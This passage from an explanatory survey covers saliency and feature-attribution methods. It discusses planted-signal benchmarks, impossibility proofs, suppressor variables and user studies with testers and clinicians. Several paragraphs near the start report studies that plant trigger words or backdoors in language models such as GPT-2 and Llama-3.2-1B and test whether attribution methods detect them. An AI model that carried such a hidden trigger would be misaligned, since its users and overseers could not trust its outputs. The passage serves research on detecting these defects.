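The made-up tokens are an extreme case because they determine the label completely. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names instead. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews. They inserted an actor's name into about 0.3% of the training reviews, using one actor for positive reviews and another for negative ones.

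The model's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% with the original names to 54.3% with the name from the negative reviews. On negative reviews, it fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the name from the positive ones. The model still used the rest of the text, which makes the test more realistic. But it also means that, although a correct map has to mark the name, nobody knows how much of the score should go to the other words.

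Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads in the model's later layers. Attention heads move information between tokens, and these ones respond to the name and push the prediction towards a label. The researchers used this finding to develop a new attribution method that traces the heads' output back to the input tokens, and they report that it detects the shortcuts effectively.

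In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison of standard methods on a newer model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model of about a billion parameters, to give a fixed response whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. A second version responded to the trigger more reliably but lost more of its other abilities. The table shows the average share of the score that fell on the trigger word. This share can be negative because the scores keep their signs.

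| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Feature ablation removes one token at a time and records how the output changes. Its perfect score is almost guaranteed, because if the response depends only on the trigger, removing any other token has no effect.

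The lower score for Shapley value sampling is more informative. If the trigger alone determined the output, the method would give every other word a value of exactly zero, however few samples it used. A score of 0.669 therefore suggests that other words did affect the output when much of the prompt was missing. LIME and Kernel SHAP also remove many words at once, so their low scores may also partly reflect how the model handles prompts with missing words.

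Lee and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients did badly because it follows a straight line between two tokens, and the points in between don't correspond to any word. They also note that the methods rank in the same order for both versions of the model, but this agreement is weak evidence because all the scores for the first version are below 0.08 and vary widely between prompts.

Attention flow is an attention-based score that is meant to trace each token's influence through all the layers. *RIFT* (2026) reports that, on the Qwen3 language models, it ranked the tokens exactly from first to last in 383 of 384 prompts. It would therefore rank a trigger highly at the start of a prompt and low at the end, regardless of how the model used it.

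A high attribution score can mislead even when the model uses the feature. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applies gradient-based attribution to the internal features of language models with backdoors. In the late layers, a feature could score highly because it helped produce the French output, even though changing it did not control the backdoor. The study therefore uses attribution only as supporting evidence, alongside experiments that switch features off or strengthen them.

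Other recent work on language models tests attribution methods without planting a known answer. For example, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on six models and seven prompts, partly by deleting the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how quickly the model's score for its response drops. This deletion test has the same strengths and weaknesses as the occlusion tests on images.

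### The rankings disagree

The tests with a known answer do not produce a consistent ranking of methods.

| Test | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, altered birds | SHAP | No clear order among the others |
| Kim and colleagues, letters and boxes | DeepLIFT, LRP, Integrated Gradients | Gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet, guided backpropagation |
| Denain and Steinhardt, class numbers | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM |
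| Bastings and colleagues, BERT | Gradient (length) | Gradient (mean), gradient times input |
| Lee and colleagues, trigger word | Feature ablation | Integrated Gradients |

Integrated Gradients is among the best methods on images and the worst on the trigger word. The difference isn't only due to different teams running the tests, because the method also responded sensibly to images in the same benchmark where it failed on text. For that benchmark, Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When the backgrounds were balanced so that they didn't predict the shape, Integrated Gradients put 95% of its score on the shape. When the backgrounds did help to predict it, this fell to 53%, as it should. DeepLIFT and gradient times input gave almost the same figures.

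Much of the disagreement has identifiable causes. A black background helps methods that multiply by the input, and a measure that adds up absolute scores penalises noisy gradients. In text, the result can depend on the choice of baseline or on whether the ranking uses signs. A method's rank in one test is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on other types of data or network. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before using a saliency method on a real model, developers train a similar model that has to rely on a known feature and check that the maps mark it. This is more useful than a general ranking, although it tests the method only on the kind of signal the developer thought to plant.

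### When nobody knows the shortcut

In all these experiments, a program compared the maps with a known answer. A user without that answer has to notice the shortcut on their own. Made-up tokens like "#0" would probably be noticed, but an actor's name in a film review looks normal.

Some uses of saliency scores need less guesswork. *Patcher* (2026) describes a way to repair a language model after someone has reported a prompt that produces an unsafe response. The method calculates how sensitive the probability of that response is to each token, then sorts the tokens into high-scoring and low-scoring groups to find the trigger. The user doesn't need to know the trigger, but the method can't be used until someone reports a prompt that contains it.

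*UNMASK* (2026) searches text data for possible shortcuts and then tests whether they affect a classifier's predictions. One of its datasets is MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It found that classifiers tend to answer "follows" when the two sentences share words. The strongest version of this pattern occurs in 88.5% of the training examples and changed the predicted probability by an average of 15 percentage points. A saliency map could highlight the shared words, but it could not show that the overlap between the sentences is what matters.

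## Proofs about what a saliency map can establish

When a saliency method fails on a planted signal, the failure might be specific to that data or network. A proof can cover a whole class of models, and some of the proofs concern methods that did fairly well in the planted-signal experiments. Unlike methods based on the positive rule, Integrated Gradients and SHAP don't lose the information from the upper layers. But even an exactly computed score for a feature often doesn't show whether the model relies on that feature.

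### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a theorem about all saliency methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Completeness means, as before, that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, here averaged over all baseline images:

$$\sum_j E_j(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(\bar{X})]$$

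Here $E_j(x)$ is the score of feature $j$, and $\bar{X}$ is the baseline. Integrated Gradients normally uses a single baseline image, while SHAP usually averages over many.

Linearity is a condition on additive models, in which each feature makes its own separate contribution: $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. For such a model, a linear method bases the score of feature $j$ only on $f_j$. Together, the two conditions leave only one possible score:

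$$E_j(x) = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(\bar{X}_j)]$$

This compares the contribution at the image with the contribution at the baseline. It contains no information about how $f_j$ behaves anywhere else.

Suppose an X-ray has a hospital tag of brightness $t = 1$, and an engineer wants to know whether the pneumonia score responds to the tag's brightness between 0.5 and 1.5. The table gives the tag's contribution to that score in four hypothetical networks. The contribution is linear between the listed points. The last two columns give the tag's saliency score at $t = 1$, with a black baseline for Integrated Gradients.

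| Network | $t=0$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=1$ | $t=1.5$ | Integrated Gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Integrated Gradients gives the tag a score of 0 in networks A and B, although A ignores the tag and B responds to it strongly. It gives the tag a score of 1 in networks C and D, although only D responds to it within the range. So no rule that uses the score to decide whether a network responds to the tag within the range can be right about all four. SHAP with the same baseline gives the same scores, so it has the same problem.

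The general proof works in the same way. It starts with one model that responds to the feature within the range and one that doesn't. It then changes both models only outside the range, until the difference between the value at the image and the average value at the baseline is the same for both. The two models then get identical scores.

To state the result, let sensitivity be the probability that a rule answers "yes" for a model that responds to the feature, and specificity the probability that it answers "no" for one that doesn't. Each is taken for the model on which the rule does worst. For any rule based on the map,

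$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

Someone who never looks at the map and answers "yes" 30% of the time already reaches 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.

The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to contain the altered ones, and a baseline that lies at least partly outside the range in question. Piecewise linear functions are rich enough, and ReLU networks can compute them. Linear models are not, because their slope is the same everywhere. If a feature of a linear model gets a nonzero score, the model must depend on that feature.

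### What the theorem leaves possible

Integrated Gradients and SHAP can still do better than guessing on many of the networks people train, because the theorem is about the worst case and doesn't show how often trained networks behave like network B. When Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on trained models, the results were close to random guessing. But Integrated Gradients detected all four of the models that Denain and Steinhardt had trained with class numbers in the corner.

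The answer also depends on what the engineer asks. If the question is what would happen if someone blacked out the tag, Integrated Gradients is exactly right for all four networks, because its score is the difference between the network's outputs at $t = 1$ and $t = 0$. The gradient is exactly right about very small changes in brightness. It isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In this example it correctly picks out B and D but misses the tag in network C because of saturation.

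Even the question about blacking out the tag can defeat Integrated Gradients and SHAP when features interact. Let $b$ be the cloudiness of the lungs, and let the pneumonia score be

$$f(t, b) = t\,(2b - 1)$$

For an X-ray with $t = 1$ and $b = 1$, the output is 1, and removing the tag lowers it to 0. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the tag a score of zero because it averages the derivative $2b - 1$, which rises steadily from −1 to 1 along the path. SHAP also gives the tag zero, because adding it before the cloudiness changes the output by −1, adding it afterwards changes the output by 1, and the two cancel. Both methods give the cloudiness the whole score of 1.

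*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a regression model with two features. For one input, the value of the first feature guarantees the prediction whatever the value of the second, yet SHAP gives the first feature a score of 0 and the second a score of 1/2. This happens because SHAP averages over inputs in which the first feature has other values, and the second feature can affect the prediction there. The scores are correct by SHAP's definition, but they mislead anyone who wants to know what determined this particular prediction.

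Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define exactly what they want to know, then run the model repeatedly on changed inputs. The engineer could paste the tag onto X-rays and count how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did in 2022.

Direct testing can require a lot of computation. A test of 10 pixels takes about 20,000 evaluations of the model, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten pixels with only three brightness levels each have 59,049 combinations, so nobody can test a whole photograph this way. Treating the tag as a single feature that is either present or absent reduces the test to a few evaluations, but then the engineer has to suspect the tag beforehand. Direct testing can therefore replace a saliency map for checking a suspected feature, but it doesn't help much with finding features to suspect.

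### How much a user has to know about the model

The impossibility theorem does not apply to the gradient, but the gradient has a similar limit. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a user can deduce from the general class of the model, its output for one input, and the explanation of that output. They call the explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the output alone would allow.

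By this definition, gradients are informative for linear models, because the gradient and one output determine the whole function. They become uninformative if the function may also contain tiny, rapid wiggles. For example, $3x + 0.001 \sin(10{,}000x)$ never differs from $3x$ by more than 0.001, but its derivative varies between −7 and 13. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if the gradient has a maximum size.

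Gradients become informative again if their rate of change is also limited. Suppose the score's gradient with respect to the tag's brightness is 3 and can change by at most 1 per unit of brightness. Lowering the brightness by 0.5 must then lower the score by between 1.375 and 1.625. Without such a limit, the gradient guarantees nothing about the effect of a 0.5 change, however precisely it is computed.

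Similarly, SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth but not when their depth is unrestricted. It is uninformative even for additive models built from such unrestricted trees, although it recovers every feature's contribution exactly. So a correct score at one point can give no information about the points around it.

Engineers who look through hundreds of maps for a pattern still face this problem. Günther and colleagues proved that any finite number of gradient or SHAP explanations remains uninformative for the unrestricted classes, because the model can match each explanation in a tiny region and do anything elsewhere. But the proof covers only what can be deduced with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave open what a user could conclude with high probability. If a corner lights up on 200 X-rays in a row, that doesn't prove anything, but it is a good reason to test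 whether the model relies on that corner.

Günther and colleagues reject the conclusion that explanations are wrong or useless, and say they can be a helpful heuristic in debugging, for example. Their framework is for tabular data, and they leave its implications for image classifiers to future work. A trained network is also a single function of limited size that its owner can run as often as they like, so the owner knows far more than the user in the theorem. The results apply more directly to someone who receives a prediction and a heat map but has no access to the model, such as a patient.

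### Suppressor variables

A map can also be right about the model and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. Suppose a model has to recover a label $z$, which is 1 or −1, from two measurements:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The disturbance $d$ is also 1 or −1 and is independent of the label. The four combinations of label and disturbance are equally likely. Subtracting the second measurement from the first removes the disturbance, so $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ always equals the label.

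| Label $z$ | Disturbance $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | (2, −1) |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | (0, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | (−2, 1) |

On its own, $x_2$ does not help predict the label, since each of its values occurs equally often with both labels. But its weight is −1, equal in magnitude to that of $x_1$, and in the two middle rows it receives the entire score. A feature like $x_2$, which improves predictions without being related to the label itself, is called a suppressor variable.

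Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular methods do in a more general version of this example. Both features contain normally distributed noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only $x_1$ also contains the label. The weights of the best classifier then have the ratio

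$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor a nonzero score when $c$ isn't zero. (The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for Integrated Gradients contains squared inputs, which is wrong for a linear model. The correct score, $w_2(x_2 - \bar{x}_2)$, leads to the same conclusion.)

Wilming and colleagues point out that the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. With $c = 0.9$ and $s_1 = 3s_2$, for instance, it is 2.7 times as large. This ratio depends partly on units, because a feature with a small spread needs a large weight to cancel the same noise. The suppressor's typical contribution to the output, its weight times its spread, is always smaller than the informative feature's in this example. Its contribution can still be larger for a single input, as the table shows.

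There is a method that gives the suppressor a score of zero. The Pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues introduced in 2014, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output:

$$a_j = \operatorname{Cov}(x_j, f(x))$$

In the small example, the output is always equal to $z$, so the scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear models by calculating the covariance only over training examples near the input. The method uses the output of a local approximation to the model instead of the true label, because using the true label would explain the task rather than the model. The paper derives a score of exactly zero for the suppressor in a three-feature example, but the derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset.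 In a small enough neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently, and the method would return roughly the ordinary weights.

### Does the model use the suppressor?

In the ordinary sense, the model does use $x_2$. If the instrument that measures $x_2$ breaks and always reads 0, the output becomes $x_1$ alone. In half the cases $x_1$ is 0 and the model can only guess, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. A map that marks $x_2$ is therefore faithful, and an engineer who relied on the Pattern scores would get no warning about the broken instrument.

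Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question whether "using a feature" is the right description. In an equivalent example, they say that the model's output is statistically independent of the suppressor and that changing the suppressor would not affect the output. The second claim is true if the change happens in the world, since a different disturbance alters both measurements and cancels out, but not if someone edits $x_2$ in the input and leaves $x_1$ alone. Saliency methods concern this latter kind of edit, as do tests that paste a tag onto an X-ray.

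The distinction matters when someone decides how to act on a highlighted feature. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects for age, and a saliency map may highlight it. A doctor who concluded from the map that age affects the risk of the disease would be wrong. Similarly, a model that gives weight to a person's sex may be using sex to predict the outcome or removing its effect from other features.

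A hospital tag could be a suppressor too. Suppose the same proportion of patients have pneumonia at two hospitals, but one hospital's scanner makes every image brighter. A network could use the tag to recognise the scanner and correct for the brightness. A map that marked the tag would be correct, but the tag would not be a shortcut, because it doesn't predict the label. The engineer could check this by counting how often the tag appears with each diagnosis. The network might still fail at a third hospital whose images have no tag.

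Haufe and colleagues conclude that methods which highlight suppressors are unreliable for checking models, finding new scientific relationships or choosing treatments. The argument is convincing for science and treatment, but it goes too far for checking models, because finding out which inputs a model depends on is a useful first step even when the reason for the dependence is unknown.

The Pattern method would also create a new problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, because it would give a high score to a shortcut that the model ignores. If a tag predicts the diagnosis and the model is accurate, the tag is correlated with the model's output, even if the model gives the tag a weight of zero.

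Nobody knows how often suppressors distort real saliency maps. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that many methods highlight suppressors, but says their effect in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data from each field.

Correlation between features also limits how well they can be ranked by importance. If a tag and a grey border always appear together, one network may rely on the tag and an equally accurate one on the border. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each network, stay the same across equally good networks, and always decide which feature ranks higher. This is a problem for someone who wants to know which feature matters in general, but an engineer checking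 one network needs only a ranking that is faithful to that network, which the theorem does not rule out.

### Different scores, same probabilities

Most saliency methods explain a class score, but users usually care about the probability that the network reports. The network turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out what happens if the same function $g(x)$ is added to every class score. The numerator and the denominator both gain a factor of $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so every probability stays the same for every image. But the gradient of each score changes:

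$$\nabla \big(S_c(x) + g(x)\big) = \nabla S_c(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, the gradient map can be anything. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every $g$.

Four small networks show what this means for a spurious signal. Each has two classes, "pneumonia" and "healthy". As before, $t$ is the brightness of the tag and $b$ is the cloudiness of the lungs.

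| Network | Pneumonia score | Healthy score | Gradient of pneumonia score for the tag | Tag affects the probability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $b$ | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | $b + 5t$ | $5t$ | 5 | No |
| 3 | $b + 5t$ | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | $b$ | $-5t$ | 0 | Yes |

Networks 1 and 2 give identical probabilities, and so do networks 3 and 4. A gradient map of the pneumonia score marks the tag in network 2, even though the tag doesn't affect that network's choice between the classes. In network 4, which does use the tag to choose, the map leaves it blank. Integrated Gradients has the same problem when applied to the pneumonia score.

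*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a VGG-19 network trained on ImageNet. Altering the network's scores without changing its probabilities badly distorted Grad-CAM maps of the scores but did not change maps of the probabilities. Haufe and colleagues note more generally that people can deliberately make saliency maps misleading.

Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the gradients of ordinary networks look so sensible when they could be arbitrary. They suggest that a class score also roughly measures how typical an image is of that class. The gradient of the bird score would then show which changes make an image look more like a typical bird, which isn't the same as showing what separates birds from other classes.

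To test this, they trained a standard 18-layer ResNet and other versions of it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had extra training to make its scores a better measure of typical images, and another had a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels that each map rated least important and measured how well the network still classified the images. Maps from these two versions identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradient maps did.

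It is odd that another network's map should explain a network better than the network's own map. This may be because the test favors maps that find the object, since replacing background pixels usually does little harm. The result fits Srinivas and Fleuret's suggestion that clear gradient maps partly reflect the photographs rather than the decision. It is also another reason not to judge a map's faithfulness by a removal test alone.

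Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid gradients of class scores if they can. Their proof still allows a gradient map to be meaningful if it explains the difference between two class scores, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the added function. A map of the difference between "pneumonia" and "healthy" therefore depends only on the probabilities. For the tag, that gradient is correctly 0 in networks 1 and 2, and 5 in networks 3 and 4.

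A map of the logarithm of the probability avoids the problem too, but it becomes faint when the network is very confident. With two classes, the gradient of the log probability is $1 - p_c$ times the gradient of the score difference, so at a probability of 0.999 it is a thousand times smaller. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise left over from training can easily dominate gradients this small.

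## Studies of people using saliency maps

Proofs and automated tests can't show how people will use a saliency map. A person may notice a strange highlight that similarity scores miss, or may see it and ignore it. Researchers have therefore asked people to judge models, predict their behaviour or make diagnoses using the maps. In most of these studies the maps made little difference, though some results favour the maps more than the papers' conclusions suggest.

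### Testing dog classifiers before sale

As part of their 2020 debugging tests, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a start-up that sells animal classifiers. They recruited through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of participants reported some experience with machine learning. The classifier was a ResNet-50 that distinguished ten dog breeds. Participants saw photographs of four breeds at a time, each with the model's prediction and a saliency map. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for sale, then picked a reason for their rating from a list or wrote their own.

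The spurious model had learned from pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The test pictures had the same backgrounds, so the model's predictions were probably mostly right, and the map was the main clue that something was wrong. The table gives the median rating, with the mean in brackets.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
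|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Spurious | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |

For each method, most participants said they based their rating of the spurious model on the map not highlighting the part they expected. But the ratings varied widely, and some participants still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from saliency maps.

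That seems too harsh for the gradient and SmoothGrad, where the mean rating fell by 1.5 and 1.8 points. It is fair for Integrated Gradients, since participants rated the spurious model slightly higher than the normal one. Integrated Gradients had matched the background best of the three in the experiment with birds and dogs, but that good score against a mask did not make its maps useful to the participants.

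Everyone in this study worked with maps, so the pasted backgrounds alone might have made people suspicious. The Integrated Gradients ratings are evidence against this, because they did not fall even though the pictures had the same kind of backgrounds.

Participants also rated a model trained on wrong labels, a model with a random top layer, and a normal model applied to breeds it had never learned. They rejected all three, mainly because the predictions were wrong. The paper describes the first model's defect as mislabelled training examples, but the researchers randomized every training label for this study, compared with only 10% in their automated experiment. A network trained on random labels gets nearly every breed wrong, so participants could reject it without a map. The result is weak evidence about whether maps can reveal a few wrong labels in an otherwise sound dataset.

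The figures for this model also contain an error. The paper reports a median of 2 and a mean of 1.31 for SmoothGrad, but if at least half the ratings are 2 or more, the mean can't be below 1.5.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noted that participants could apparently choose only one reason for each rating. A wrong label is more obvious than an odd map, so someone who noticed both would probably have chosen the label as the reason. The reviewer suggested asking participants only about correct predictions. Another reviewer objected that the study had not examined what participants knew about machine learning or how the researchers had briefed them.

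### Warning people about spurious signals

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned 200 participants to two groups and told only one group that the models might rely on spurious signals. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants again rated dog classifiers on the five-point scale. They saw either SmoothGrad maps, concept scores from TCAV, the training images with the most influence on the prediction, or the predictions alone.

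The table gives the median ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, apparently from a comparison with the mean rating of people who saw only predictions.

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
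| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the spurious model, probably because each concept score has a name. Someone who has heard about hospital tags can look for the tag's score, while a map shows only a bright patch that the viewer has to interpret.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know about the signal. The table supports this if "works" means that a typical tester rejects the model. A tester who gives a 3 has not rejected the model, so a faulty model could still reach customers.

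But the maps did have some effect. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the spurious model a 3, significantly lower than the 4 it got from people who saw only predictions. The group with maps gave the normal model a 4, so the maps didn't just make them more critical of everything. People who saw influential training images gave both models a 3, so they may just have been more sceptical in general.

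SmoothGrad did as well as concept scores when measured by the gap between the two models' ratings. With both methods, the median rating was one point lower for the spurious model in both groups. The warned users of concept scores stand out because they gave the spurious model a 2, but they also gave the normal model only a 3. Whether their 2 counts as detection and SmoothGrad's 3 as failure therefore depends partly on the cutoff.

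Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. Suppose 12 of 25 testers reject a model outright with a 1 and the other 13 give it a 3. The median is 3 and the mean is 2.04. If 13 give it a 3 and 12 give it a 5, the median is still 3, but the mean is 3.96. The asterisks in the table show that such differences occurred. Without a warning, the normal model got a median of 4 both with SmoothGrad maps and with no explanation, yet the test found a significant difference between the means.

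A rating also doesn't show whether the person found the signal. Someone could give the spurious model a 2 because the map looked noisy, or a 4 after noticing the signal and deciding it was harmless.

### Predicting a network's mistakes

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG-16 network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar training images and the network's results on them. Half the participants saw saliency maps for these examples and half saw the network's class scores, so some saw both and some saw neither. No one saw a saliency map for the photograph they were making a prediction about.

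People with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference was just significant (p = 0.045) and amounted to less than one extra correct answer out of 14. The class scores made no significant difference.

The paper gives two sets of figures for participants' accuracy on the network's mistakes. In the results, participants answered correctly for 36.7% of the animals the network missed and 46.9% of its false alarms. In the conclusion, the figures are 43.8% and 49.2%. Both sets fit the overall results if the first covers all participants and the second only those with maps. If so, and if the groups were the same size, the figures for participants without maps can be found by subtraction.

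| What the network did | Photographs | Correct predictions with maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | 6 | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| Missed the animal | 4 | 43.8% | 29.6% |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 4 | 49.2% | 44.6% |

If this reading is correct, the benefit came almost entirely from the network's mistakes, where an engineer needs help most. People's scores on the photographs the network got right didn't fall, as they would have if the maps had only made people more pessimistic. Even with maps, people did worse than chance on the mistakes. Eight photographs is a small sample, though, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't allow conclusions about each type of result.

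The maps also changed which features participants thought the network used. Features that a map could highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9% of those listed by people with maps and 54.6% of those listed by people without. People without maps mentioned the background and colours more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps may draw attention away from properties like contrast and lighting, which aren't tied to a particular place in the image. That would make a spurious signal like blur harder to find.

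The maps came from a version of LRP (α2β1). Sixt and colleagues had found that this version's results hardly depend on the upper layers, so a method that reflects more of the network might have helped more. The researchers had chosen LRP over LIME partly because most people in their pilot studies preferred maps that followed the outlines of objects.

### Maps that don't belong to the model

Some experiments apply the idea of the randomization test to people by checking whether they react differently when the map is unrelated to the prediction. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) recruited 1,058 people online to guess ages from photographs of faces. Most first saw a neural network's guess. Some also saw an Integrated Gradients map, either from that network or from a second network trained on pictures whose background brightness depended on the person's age. Others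 saw random blobs near the edge of the picture.

| What participants saw | Average error in years | How reasonable the maps seemed (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Network's guess | 8.4 | |
| Guess and its own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Guess and map from the spurious network | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |
| Guess from "Pat the AI", with a picture of a robot | 8.0 | |

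Seeing the network's guess made people's own guesses more accurate, but none of the maps changed their error significantly. Giving the network a name and a face worked as well as giving its real explanation. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people stayed to the network's guess, and bad maps didn't significantly reduce it. On average, participants found even the random maps fairly reasonable. One wrote that the network recognised the face poorly but that its ages sounded mostly correct.

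For this task, that person's reasoning was sound. The guesses always came from the good network, so anyone who rejected them because of a bad map would probably have done worse. The experiment shows that people don't automatically distrust a prediction when the map looks wrong, but it doesn't show what they would do if the model relied on a spurious correlation. The estimates also don't rule out an effect on trust. The true map could have brought people up to 1.08 years closer to the network's guess, and the random map could have moved them up to 1.48 years further away.

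Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) used a stronger control in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. They asked 320 people to decide whether a ResNet-34's label for a photograph was right. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it. Some people also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of the image that best supports the label. Others saw a heat map from a salient-object detector, a separate program that highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

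The table gives the average accuracy on a mixture of ordinary photographs and photographs altered to fool the network.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly on ImageNet, so a map can be as useful to people as Grad-CAM even if it contains no information about the classifier. Researchers therefore can't prove that a map is faithful by showing that people do better with it.

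These percentages make people's performance look better than it was. The network had misclassified two thirds of the pictures in the collection, so a person who rejected every label would have been correct about 67% of the time. On dog breeds, every group scored below that.

Nguyen and colleagues also calculated how people would do on a natural mix of ordinary photographs, and the heat maps did help with these. On ImageNet, a program that accepted every label above the best confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and people with heat maps reached up to 88.8%. But the salient-object maps also improved accuracy. The maps may have helped by directing people's eyes to the object, which they could then identify themselves.

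Prior knowledge probably explains why the benefit disappeared for dogs. Most people can check whether a photograph shows a pot, but few can tell similar breeds apart. Participants did worse on ordinary dog photographs than the program, which reached 81.1%, whether they saw heat maps or only the program's confidence. The heat maps often marked a large part of the dog's body without showing which feature distinguished the breed.

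Knowledge of machine learning may not make this task much easier. In a small follow-up on ImageNet, five researchers using Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and six using similar training images were right 76.7% of the time. The groups are too small for a firm comparison.

### Clinicians and biased models

Doctors know which parts of an X-ray matter for a diagnosis, so they should be better at recognising a misleading highlight. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, using written cases of patients in acute respiratory failure. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw a model's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw the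 predictions alone.

According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a normal model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one biased model's explanations highlighted the irrelevant signs it relied on, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

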